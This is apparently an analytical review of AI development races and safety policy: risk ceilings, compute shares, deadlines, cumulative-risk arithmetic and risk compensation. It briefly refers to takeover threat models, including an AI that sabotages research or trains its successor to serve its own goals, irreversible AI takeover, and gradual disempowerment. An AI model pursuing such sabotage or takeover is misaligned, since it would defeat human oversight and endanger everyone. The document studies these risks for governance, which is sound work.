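The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, or split it in a tie. A winning or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and it was multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

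Players with a fixed risk target would have chosen Unsafe one and a half times as often in the 60 percent group as in the 90 percent group. The researchers planned this comparison in advance and found no significant difference. If players really behaved the same in both groups, the offset was zero. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either.

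The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, seemed to choose Unsafe more often. But after the first round, neither of the other groups differed significantly from it once the analysis controlled for earlier events in the race.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. When the race was tied and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that the player would now choose Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite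 direction.

The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and they warn that the patterns don't prove cause and effect. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much less often people would choose Unsafe without one.

The rules also let players who expected to lose collect the higher payments for Unsafe at little risk, because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, would harm the losers too. Companies also have boards, regulators and reputations to consider, and they usually have far more than nine rounds in which to respond to one another. The experiment makes it plausible that carelessness spreads between rivals, but it's a poor guide to how much of a company's speed comes from fear of losing.

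### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord asks each company for four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

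The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race in his model, because each lab still gains as much by arriving early. Passing the four layers into law would make them binding but would still leave each lab free to choose its speed. In his model, a binding common rule on research shares would slow the race. The race would also slow if every lab published its capability findings immediately, since no lab could then get ahead. In practice, companies delay releases and keep some work private.

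Even so, Gan's numbers give the accord some support. If audits led every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, slightly more than it would fall if one lab almost stopped its capability research. But the accord requires no such share, and Gan's model doesn't measure how well audits work.

Supporters also expect benefits that the model leaves out. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, and that Washington is considering giving the agreement legal force. A voluntary agreement could let companies and auditors learn which controls work before a law makes them mandatory.

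Outside auditors might help slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. They suggest that evaluators who track a company's internal research could help rivals notice sooner. The accord's auditors could do this only if rivals learned what they found, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. Better information also wouldn't help where the hazard is so low that racing is the only stable pattern.

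The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could also discuss pace at those meetings. But an agreement between competitors to slow down could raise antitrust problems, so they might need the government's permission.

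## Risk ceilings, deadlines and compute shares

A government that wants safer AI can limit the danger a developer creates or the speed at which it builds. A risk ceiling caps the risk a developer may run in a set period. Under a ceiling, a better safety technique lets the developer build stronger models sooner while staying at the cap. Under a fixed schedule or fixed shares of computing power, the same technique lowers the risk without changing the dates. A binding ceiling is therefore the clearest case of the fixed-target argument, because the regulator has given the developer a risk target that we would otherwise have to guess at.

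### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes four ways the US government could slow the most advanced AI development. The last column of the table applies Gan's distinction, from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, between rules that fix dates and rules that fix the level of hazard.

| Option | Example | Effect of a better safety technique |
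|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Lower risk, same dates |
| Minimum compute shares | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for safety research | Lower risk, same dates |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Lower risk, same dates |
| Risk cap | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | Same monthly risk, earlier dates |

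The pause is a stopgap that needs little preparation. Under the minimum shares, companies would have to publish almost all the work they did with the safety share. Auditors then wouldn't need to separate safety research from capability research, because a company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost while its rivals also got the results. The authors still expect some capability spillover. They assume that the 25 percent safety share would advance capability as much as using another 5 percent of computing power for capability research. The two minimums leave only 5 percent for such research.

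The rule on older models slows development most when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then furthest behind. It also delays the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own goals. The paper proposes starting with the simplest option and working towards the risk cap, its best guess at the ideal rule.

### Where the 1 percent comes from

The AI Futures Project bases the 1 percent on Gan's example for his racing model. The example has three companies, an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. The project supposes that a cap could reduce this risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China, which it equates to roughly 1 percent per company per month.

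They don't show the calculation, but the numbers fit if each company runs the same monthly risk r for 18 months. That makes 54 company-months, and a 40 percent total risk requires

(1 − r)^54 = 0.6

which gives r = 0.94 percent. But a cap is supposed to slow development. If the period lasted 30 months, using the extra year that the authors think the United States could afford, the same total would allow only about 0.57 percent. They call themselves highly uncertain about the inputs, and add that the limit for any single month would have to be above the average because the early months are less dangerous.

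They also admit that 1 percent is enormous by ordinary standards. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

The proposal is to set the cap at the level of risk the United States could achieve alone, then tighten or relax it as China's behaviour becomes clearer. By that logic, a major safety advance should lead to a lower cap, since the country could then achieve less than 40 percent. Part of the safety gain would go towards lowering risk. If the government left the cap at 1 percent, companies could use the whole gain to move faster.

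### The case for and against a cap

The AI Futures Project favours a cap on risk because it limits danger directly, whereas speed and computing power are only proxies. Under a cap, companies would have a reason to use safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient, to pay for expensive monitoring, and to withdraw a model caught misbehaving. They could also move faster when they had a strong safety case, meaning a convincing argument that their systems were safe enough. The project counts the extra speed as a benefit because it would give people more time with capable AI that could help with safety research and improve institutions.

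So the authors want the same response that is the problem in the fixed-target argument. Under a cap, companies can use a safety gain to move faster, but that prospect also gives them a reason to produce the gain. A fixed research share doesn't provide that incentive. If a cap led companies to develop safety techniques they would otherwise neglect, it could do better than it appears to in a comparison that takes a single technique as given. The post gives no estimate of how strong this incentive would be.

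The paper lists several ways a risk cap could fail. Assessors might lack the skill to judge the risk, and companies would press them to find it low. A hostile government could use these subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, while a compute rule applies equally to everyone. A monthly limit also does little to encourage safety research that takes years to produce results, and it may miss indirect dangers such as a rival stealing the model.

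*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published on the same organisation's blog, takes the objection about judgement further. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. In that situation, a cap could let developers speed up on the basis of safety gains that don't exist. Westover also thinks a rule that stops companies only at the point of danger acts too late, like a plan to drive towards a cliff and brake near the edge.

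Other recent proposals from the group would limit research itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on computing power for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid AI self-improvement) by a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent a takeover. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Lifland (2026) supports pausing AI research and development as soon as possible because he thinks very low risk requires many years of slower progress.

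Compute limits are easier to state than risk limits, but they also need checking. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all such restrictions depend on audited reports of how companies use their chips, since a company could otherwise do forbidden research on unmonitored chips.

The broader idea of pacing often implies a risk ceiling. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slowing down when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. He adds that no one knows how to do this in practice.

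### How long a ceiling takes to meet

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* turns the AI Futures Project's example into a model. The ceiling is a hazard of 4.9 percent a month for the three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each. Development at full speed would exceed it in month 13. Until then, the hazard stays below the ceiling, so better safety lowers the hazard without changing the pace of development.

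Without any protection from safety research, the final model would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.84 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.94 months:

Minimum time = 5.84 × 2.94 = 17.2 months

If safety research becomes twice as productive, each halving takes 1.47 months and the minimum falls to 8.6 months. The ceiling stays the same, and so does the hazard of the final model if the lab finishes as soon as the rule allows. Under a fixed schedule, the lab would keep working on safety for the full 17.2 months and achieve twice as many halvings.

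| | Original productivity | Doubled, under the ceiling | Doubled, under a fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of safety research | 17.2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| Halvings of the hazard | 5.84 | 5.84 | 11.7 |
| Final hazard per month | 4.9% | 4.9% | under 0.1% |

The last column extends the same formula. Another 5.84 halvings divide the hazard by 57 again, bringing it far below the ceiling.

A technique can also reduce risk once, without making later research faster. If it halved the danger of every model, the lab would need one fewer halving, which would save 2.9 months under the ceiling or halve the final hazard under the fixed schedule.

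No real lab could match the 17.2-month minimum, because a lab that uses all its computing power for safety research makes no progress on capability. The model also assumes that what researchers learn from weak AI systems keeps making much stronger ones safer.

### Promising both low risk and a short delay

A government may want to promise a deadline as well as a ceiling, so that a foreign rival doesn't overtake its companies. In Gan's scenario, development may take at most 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. Whether 30 months is long enough depends on how productive safety research is, which the government doesn't know when it has to choose its rule.

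At the assumed productivity, the 17.2-month minimum is within the 30-month deadline. At half that productivity, the minimum is 34.4 months, and no rule can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline. Meeting both requires at least 17.2/30, or about 57%, of the assumed productivity. Any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard is impossible to meet on time if productivity is low enough. A government can therefore guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline only if it has evidence that productivity is high enough.

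Meeting the 0.57 bound isn't enough by itself, because the lab must also develop the model. Gan finds a plan that works if productivity is 0.69 or above. The lab stops capability research for 12 months and uses all its computing power for safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original 18-month path with one eighth of the total instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Gan's model doesn't show whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69. If half of the safety knowledge fails to carry over to stronger models, the 12-month pause plan needs a productivity of 1.07, which is more than the scenario assumes.

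Customers receive nothing for 30 months under the plan and lose 13 percent of the value of their services over five years. If productivity is as high as the scenario assumes, the total risk is only 2 percent.

Better evidence can lead the government to give up some of that safety. Suppose it learns that productivity is definitely no lower than the scenario assumes. It can then choose a cheaper plan with 7.5 months of initial safety work, which costs customers 4.1 percent over five years. This plan still meets the ceiling and the deadline, but its total risk is 8 percent. The productivity of safety research has not changed, but the government has given up a margin that it kept while it was unsure.

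### The same research under two rules

Gan also simulates a risk ceiling and a set of minimum compute shares when safety research is less productive than expected. Under the ceiling, the lab slows down just enough to stay at the limit and moves the freed computing power to safety research. Under the minimum shares, capability research gets 7.7 percent of computing power and safety research 25 percent throughout. In each row, Gan adjusts the danger of the models so that the risk at full speed remains 75 percent.

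| Productivity of safety research | Delay, ceiling | Total risk, ceiling | Delay, compute shares | Total risk, compute shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 52 months | 95.1% | 12 months | 59.7% |
| One half | 25 months | 81.6% | 12 months | 40.3% |
| As assumed | 12 months | 64.5% | 12 months | 16.4% |

As safety research improves down the table, the delay shortens under the ceiling and stays at 12 months under the compute shares. Total risk falls under both. Under the ceiling, it falls because a lab that finishes sooner spends fewer months near the monthly limit. While the ceiling binds, the added speed therefore fully offsets the safety gain in the monthly hazard but only partly offsets it in total risk.

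The gap in risk between the two rules is large mostly because this lab doesn't slow down until it reaches the ceiling. The plan that begins with a year of safety research meets the same ceiling with the same 12 months of delay, and cuts the total risk to 2 percent at the assumed productivity. That supports Westover's worry about late braking, although the early plan also takes much more computing power from customers.

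The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when models are more dangerous and can help with safety research. In Gan's baseline, however, a 12-month pause that moves research computing power into safety works best at the very beginning, when it reduces the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Waiting until month 9 becomes best if safety research grows three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost. Even then, the late pause leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate one.

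Rules that fix dates have their own weakness, as they can increase the total risk if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, the minimum compute shares raise it by 5.4 points, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model. The rule on older models raises it by 16.8 points. Under a ceiling, the failure of the research would at least show up as a longer delay, provided that the assessors measured the hazard correctly.

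Compute shares also limit only how a lab divides its computing power, so a lab could buy more chips to recover its speed, as Gan notes. If a safety technique attracted customers whose money paid for those chips, some of the gain from the technique would still turn into speed.

### Who gives up the computing power

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether a lab that gives safety research more computing power should take it from customers or from capability research. He starts from the same 18-month scenario and his racing labs' split of computing power: 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during those 18 months.

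If customers lose services at a constant rate, safety's share rises to 14.8 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. Doing the safety work earlier lowers the risk to 51 percent for the same loss of services. In that case, the lab starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Safety knowledge gained early makes every later model safer, and customers lose less at the start because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models then.

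Capability research stays at 50 percent of compute throughout, so every new level of capability arrives on its original date. If full speed carried a 25 percent risk instead, the same approach would reduce it to 14 percent. In both cases, letting the lab cut capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point.

This reduction in risk doesn't depend on slowing anyone down. Under such a rule, more productive safety research would also lower the risk without making stronger models arrive sooner, unless the research itself advanced capability.

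At the allocation Gan examines, each unit of computing power moved into safety removes 25 percent more hazard if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because researchers have more time to learn before each stronger model arrives. But slowing capability research also delays the finished system and what it would provide to customers. Taking computing power from customers gives up less for the same reduction in hazard if they can use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's computing power once capability research ends. If they can't, capability research should give up some of its share too. It should also do so when society is willing to accept a larger loss of services, since each further cut hurts customers more.

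The answer also changes when research already takes more than about 64 percent of a lab's computing power. Taking a little from research then causes so little delay that research becomes the better source of computing power for safety, however much customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the true research share could be below 64 percent. If it is above, Gan's model favours slowing capability research to do more safety work.

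## Risk per decision and risk added up over time

The effect of "constant risk" on total risk depends on the unit the limit applies to, such as a month or a release. If a developer uses a better safety technique to move faster, its total risk may fall with a limit of 1 percent a month but rise with a limit of 1 percent per release.

### How small risks add up

If a developer runs a risk r on n occasions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

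Total risk = 1 − (1 − r)^n

For small risks, n decisions that each carry a risk r add up to a total risk a little less than n × r. For example, a risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year.

The table compares four ways of holding risk constant during the transition to advanced AI.

| What stays constant | Slower development | Faster development | Effect of speed on total risk |
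|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per month | 26% over 30 months | 17% over 18 months | Falls |
| 1% per release | 6% over 6 releases | 17% over 18 releases | Rises |
| 1% per step in capability | 10% over 10 steps | 10% over the same 10 steps | None |
| 10% for the whole transition | 10% | 10% | None |

Under the monthly limit of 1 percent, a developer that takes 30 months runs a total risk of 26 percent. If a technique halves the risk of each month and the developer still takes 30 months, the total falls to 14 percent. If the developer instead speeds up until the monthly risk is back at 1 percent, it finishes in 18 months with a total risk of 17 percent. The speedup offsets 100 percent of the safety gain per month, but only about 21 percent of the gain over the whole transition. Two researchers studying the same company could therefore disagree about whether it had used up its safety gain, because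 one measured monthly risk and the other measured total risk.

The total is also lower only if the danger ends when the developer reaches its goal. Gan assumes in his racing model that it does, for example because a highly capable AI that is still under control could help make its successors safe. If the developer spends the 12 months it saved building something still more dangerous, at the same 1 percent risk a month, the total returns to 26 percent.

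With a limit on risk per release, total risk depends on how the developer uses a safety improvement. Over 18 months, a company makes 6 releases if it releases a model every three months and 18 if it releases one every month. If better safeguards lead it to switch from the first schedule to the second while each release still carries a 1 percent risk, total risk nearly triples. The company could instead take larger steps. Suppose it planned ten releases, each one step more capable than the last, and a technique halves the risk of each step. It could then advance two steps per release at the same 1 percent risk and reach the same end point in five releases, with a total risk of 5 percent. Ten releases at 0.5 percent each would carry the same total risk, so taking larger steps offsets none of the reduction.

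This difference disappears if the limit applies to each step in capability, because the number of releases no longer matters. A developer that lets the risk of each step return to 1 percent, perhaps by testing each new model less, again ends up with a total risk of 10 percent, but sooner. The total would exceed 10 percent if the developer also advanced capability further than planned.

Under a cap on risk for the whole transition, the allowed monthly risk falls as the transition gets longer. A 10 percent cap allows 0.58 percent a month over 18 months or 0.35 percent over 30. A monthly ceiling limits the total only loosely. The 4.9 percent ceiling in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* would permit a total risk of up to 77 percent over 30 months, although the plans simulated there stay well below that total. According to the paper, a budget for the accumulated hazard would limit the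 total directly.

Someone would still have to choose the size of the budget. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He found that selfish actors should accept even more risk, and warned that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk.

### State hazard and step hazard

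How speed affects risk also depends on where the danger comes from. According to the EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk*, the distinction between state and step risks appears to come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An asteroid is a state risk, because one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The entry suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

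AI development probably involves both kinds of risk. A model in use can do harm on any day, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Suppose each of ten steps in capability carries a 0.5 percent risk, and using the current model adds 0.3 percent a month. Going faster reduces only the risk that builds up over time, so the total is about 13 percent if development takes 30 months and 10 percent if it takes 18.

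Going faster also leaves less time to learn about safety. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual rate removes about 8 percent of the hazard still ahead. A one-month pause therefore lowers total risk if it removes more hazard than the current model adds during another month of use. If the hazard ahead adds up to 0.14 and the current model adds 0.003 a month, the pause removes about 0.011 and adds 0.003, so it is worthwhile. Near the end, with only 0.02 still ahead, the same pause would remove less than 0.002, so finishing without it would be safer.

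*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the very start would lower the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The lab keeps adding chips during the pause, so it later passes through the most dangerous levels of capability more quickly. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the lab spends the year with a more dangerous model.

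This result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If rushing through several steps at once is more dangerous than taking them one at a time, catching up after a pause could increase total risk.

### Growth and the chance of long-term survival

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies the same question for technology as a whole. It examines how faster progress affects the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

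Their first model contains only state hazard, and the hazard at any time depends on the level of technology. Adding up over all levels gives

Cumulative risk X = sum of (yearly hazard at each level × years spent at that level)

Chance of survival = exp(−X)

Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level, so it lowers X whenever X is finite. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain unless a permanent acceleration makes X finite. Faster progress can make the next few years more dangerous by bringing a dangerous technology forward, but in this model it can't reduce the chance of long-term survival. Permanent stagnation reduces that chance to zero. For example, at a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000.

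The first model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, so the second adds spending on safety. Society consumes a fraction x of what its technology A could provide and gives up the rest to reduce risk:

Hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

Here β is larger than α, so a society could become safer by holding its consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety. A poor society sets x = 1, and its hazard rises as technology advances. As people get richer, they give up more for safety, for the reasons Jones gives, and the hazard peaks and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in pollution.

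Long-term survival is possible in this model only if γ, the curvature of utility from Jones's models, is greater than 1. In the simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is roughly 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

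Step hazard makes the result less clear. In the third model, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe as a model of transition risk, the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Moving twice as fast through a stretch of technology multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time, so the risk of the whole stretch is multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1). That risk falls by 29 percent if ζ = 0.5, stays the same if ζ = 1 and doubles if ζ = 2.

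A society that chooses its safety spending well can tolerate a higher ζ, because it spends more on safety as danger grows. Once it has begun this spending, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. But the formula assumes that one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. This is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model is far from a thorough study of transition risk.

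If all the danger comes from new steps, stopping completely is safest. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there can be a limit to how fast growth should be when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

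### Whether the result carries over to AI developers

Some readers have applied the paper directly to AI. *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, please!, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years rather than 20 reduces exposure to risk. That is right for state hazard, which accumulates over time. But if each step carries a 1 percent risk, the total is about 10 percent on either schedule.

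A more serious difficulty is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model speeds up every technology equally, including those that protect people. A company that turns a safety gain into faster AI development speeds up mainly AI, while laws and institutions may change no faster than before. A slide presentation of the paper includes an example in which safety policy improves on a fixed schedule. The hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x = 1/(1 + t)² reflects safety policy. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. This example is probably a better guide than the main result for a developer that outpaces everyone else's precautions.

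The paper's result also depends on people spending more on safety as they get richer. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of a 2019 draft by Aschenbrenner, one commenter objects that even rich countries build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered or falling behind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. The races described earlier suggest that rivalry between AI developers could be severe enough, but it is harder to say whether it would last.

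Another reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when most discussions of AI risk cover 20 to 100. The later paper has the same long horizon. By its formula, the hazard in the simulation eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so much of the remaining risk lies centuries ahead. A transition to advanced AI that lasts 18 or 30 months leaves little time for growing wealth to change how much people spend on safety.

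Some participants also thought today's technology is nearly harmless, so halting growth would be almost safe. Nuclear arsenals are a reason to doubt this, because they would remain after a halt. But the objection is stronger for AI if most of the danger comes from models nobody has built yet.

### What a limit on each decision leaves out

The industry's total risk depends on the number of companies as well as the limit for each one. At 1 percent a month for 18 months, one company runs a total risk of 17 percent. Three such companies together run a risk of 42 percent, and five run 60 percent, even though each stays within its limit. To keep the total constant, a regulator would have to tighten each company's limit whenever another company entered the industry.

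A limit per release also leaves out the risk from using a model before release. If a company uses a new model in its own research for six months, at a risk of 0.5 percent a month, it has run a total risk of about 3 percent before deciding whether to release the model. If a safety technique led the company to start using the model internally a few months earlier, that total would rise, but the release assessment would look the same.

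Some harms may not depend on any single decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) distinguishes decisive existential risks from accumulative ones, in which the side effects of growth build up. One example is gradual disempowerment, where people lose their influence over a world that AI increasingly runs. Each release might add so little risk that it stays within any reasonable limit. According to the paper, an AI in charge of the economy might also underestimate such a danger if its values had become fixed before anyone recognised the problem.

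Assessing each decision separately can also make safety research seem less useful than it is. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual rate reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If that cut the risk of each of ten releases from 1 percent to 0.36 percent, the total risk would fall from about 10 percent to 3.5 percent. An assessor who considered only the next release would count about a tenth of the benefit.

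### When the total stops growing

At a constant risk of 1 percent per release, the total risk reaches 63 percent after 100 releases and 95 percent after 300. The total can level off if later releases are safer. For example, if the first release carries a 1 percent risk and each later one is 10 percent safer than the last, the risks are 1 percent, 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on, and the total stays below 10 percent however many releases there are.

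Even a slower improvement may be enough in practice. If the risks of successive releases are 1 percent, a half of 1 percent, a third of 1 percent and so on, the total risk is only about 13 percent after a million releases. Repeated small risks therefore don't have to end in disaster soon. But if the risk falls this slowly, catastrophe is still certain eventually. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity has a chance of long-term survival because the hazard eventually falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, as in the first example.

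A developer with a fixed target per release can't use this reply, because it responds to each safety improvement by making the next model capable enough to bring the risk back to 1 percent. Its total risk stops growing only if the dangerous releases stop, perhaps because it reaches its performance boundary or builds a system that makes later releases safe. It would then have to say roughly how many releases away that is, since the total risk is about 10 percent over ten releases and 63 percent over a hundred.

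## Better measurement of risk compared with lower risk

Nobody can observe the true risk, so a developer can apply a limit such as 1 percent per release only to its own estimate. Some safety research changes the danger itself, for example by making a model refuse dangerous requests. Other research mainly changes the estimate, including capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do), audits (outside checks of a developer's claims), interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and safety cases.

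When a system becomes safer, a developer with a fixed risk target can always build a stronger one, but the developer's response to a better measurement depends on the result. It can speed up if the system is less dangerous than estimated, and has to slow down or add safeguards if the system is more dangerous. If the measurement confirms the old estimate with more certainty, the response depends on how the developer treats uncertainty.

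Some research both measures risk and lowers it, as when interpretability reveals a fault that the developer then repairs. Trammell uses the term "safety work" only for work that makes the system itself safer, so he excludes evaluations. In *Notes on risk compensation*, he suggests evaluations as an alternative to safety work when developers underestimate the danger. He adds that evaluations might also backfire, but for different reasons.

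### Keeping a margin for uncertainty

Suppose a developer deploys a system only if its estimate of the risk, multiplied by a safety margin, is below 1 percent. With a margin of 2.5, it accepts an estimated risk of up to 0.4 percent. After running better tests, it decides that a margin of 1.25 is enough, so it accepts up to 0.8 percent. If it always builds up to its limit, it now takes about twice the risk, even though the tests themselves didn't make any system more dangerous.

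Under this rule, better measurement therefore raises the risk. By contrast, a technique that halved the danger of every system would leave the risk at the same 0.4 percent, because this developer would use it to build a stronger system.

The developer is still keeping its promise. Suppose it sets each margin so that the true risk exceeds the 1 percent limit in only one release in 20. If the estimate is a median and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average risk is 0.47 percent with the larger margin and 0.81 percent with the smaller one. A regulator who wants fewer catastrophes overall would have to tighten the limit as tests improve.

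### Deploying on the best estimate

A developer might instead use no margin and deploy whenever its best estimate of the risk is below 1 percent. Suppose it has 100 candidate systems, 50 with a true risk of 0.5 percent and 50 with a true risk of 2 percent. A test sorts them into these two groups but sometimes misclassifies one, and the developer deploys every system the test puts in the safer group.

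| Test accuracy | Safer systems released | More dangerous systems released | Average true risk of a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35 | 15 | 0.95% |
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 0.65% |
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 0.50% |

The developer believes that every system it releases carries a 0.5 percent risk. This is too optimistic because the developer's rule lets through dangerous systems whose risk the test underestimates. The test also overestimates the risk of some safer systems, but the developer holds those back, so that error can't cause a catastrophe. Raising the test's accuracy from 70 to 90 percent cuts the average risk by almost a third, and the developer still releases 50 systems.

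This reduction lasts only if the developer keeps taking the test at face value. A developer that knew the 70 percent test's error rate would estimate that a system that passed carried a 0.95 percent risk, just under its 1 percent limit. With the 90 percent test, the estimate would be 0.65 percent, and the developer could build stronger systems until the risk reached the limit. Better measurement therefore lowers risk most reliably at developers that haven't accounted for how inaccurate their measurements are.

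### Beliefs that are wrong on average

Random errors sometimes make a system look too safe and sometimes too dangerous. A biased developer makes the same kind of mistake every time. Trammell considers one that always overestimates the existing safety work by a factor of two. In his one-developer model, this leads it to choose a capability of 2S − k instead of S − k. With k = 1, the chance of survival is:

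| Safety work S | Survival if the developer's belief is accurate | Survival if it overestimates S by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 61% | 22% |
| 4 | 47% | 17% |
| 8 | 42% | 15% |

At S = 4, doubling the safety work would reduce the overconfident developer's chance of survival from 17 to 15 percent. Correcting its belief would raise the chance to 47 percent. The correction wouldn't make any given system safer, but it would lead the developer to cut capability from 7 to 3.

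A constant error like this one doesn't change the direction in which safety work moves the risk, but misjudging how much each addition helps can. Trammell represents that mistake with an exponent, z, so that the developer believes the chance of survival is

exp(−C/S^z)

while the true chance is still exp(−C/S). If z is above 1, the developer overrates improvements. With k = 0, survival at S = 1 is 37 percent whatever z is. Doubling the safety work leaves it at 37 percent if z = 1, as before. But survival falls to 14 percent if z = 2, and rises to 49 percent if z = 0.5.

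A developer that underrates a technique keeps part of the safety gain, so Trammell advises preferring work that developers underrate. The extreme case would be making systems safer in secret, but he doubts this is practical because a developer normally has to know about a technique to use it.

One commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argued that if people believe a project reduced risk by much more than it did, it is worth telling them, because otherwise the project may have done net harm. The commenter compared overrated safety work to greenwashing. Trammell agreed after the commenter clarified that the point was about particular projects, not AI safety as a whole.

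By the same reasoning, an accurate evaluation will encourage a developer to speed up if the developer had overestimated how dangerous its systems are. The case for using evaluations to slow developers down therefore depends on developers being too optimistic. Trammell notes that many people who work on AI safety think the big companies are too optimistic, but his model can't show whether they are right.

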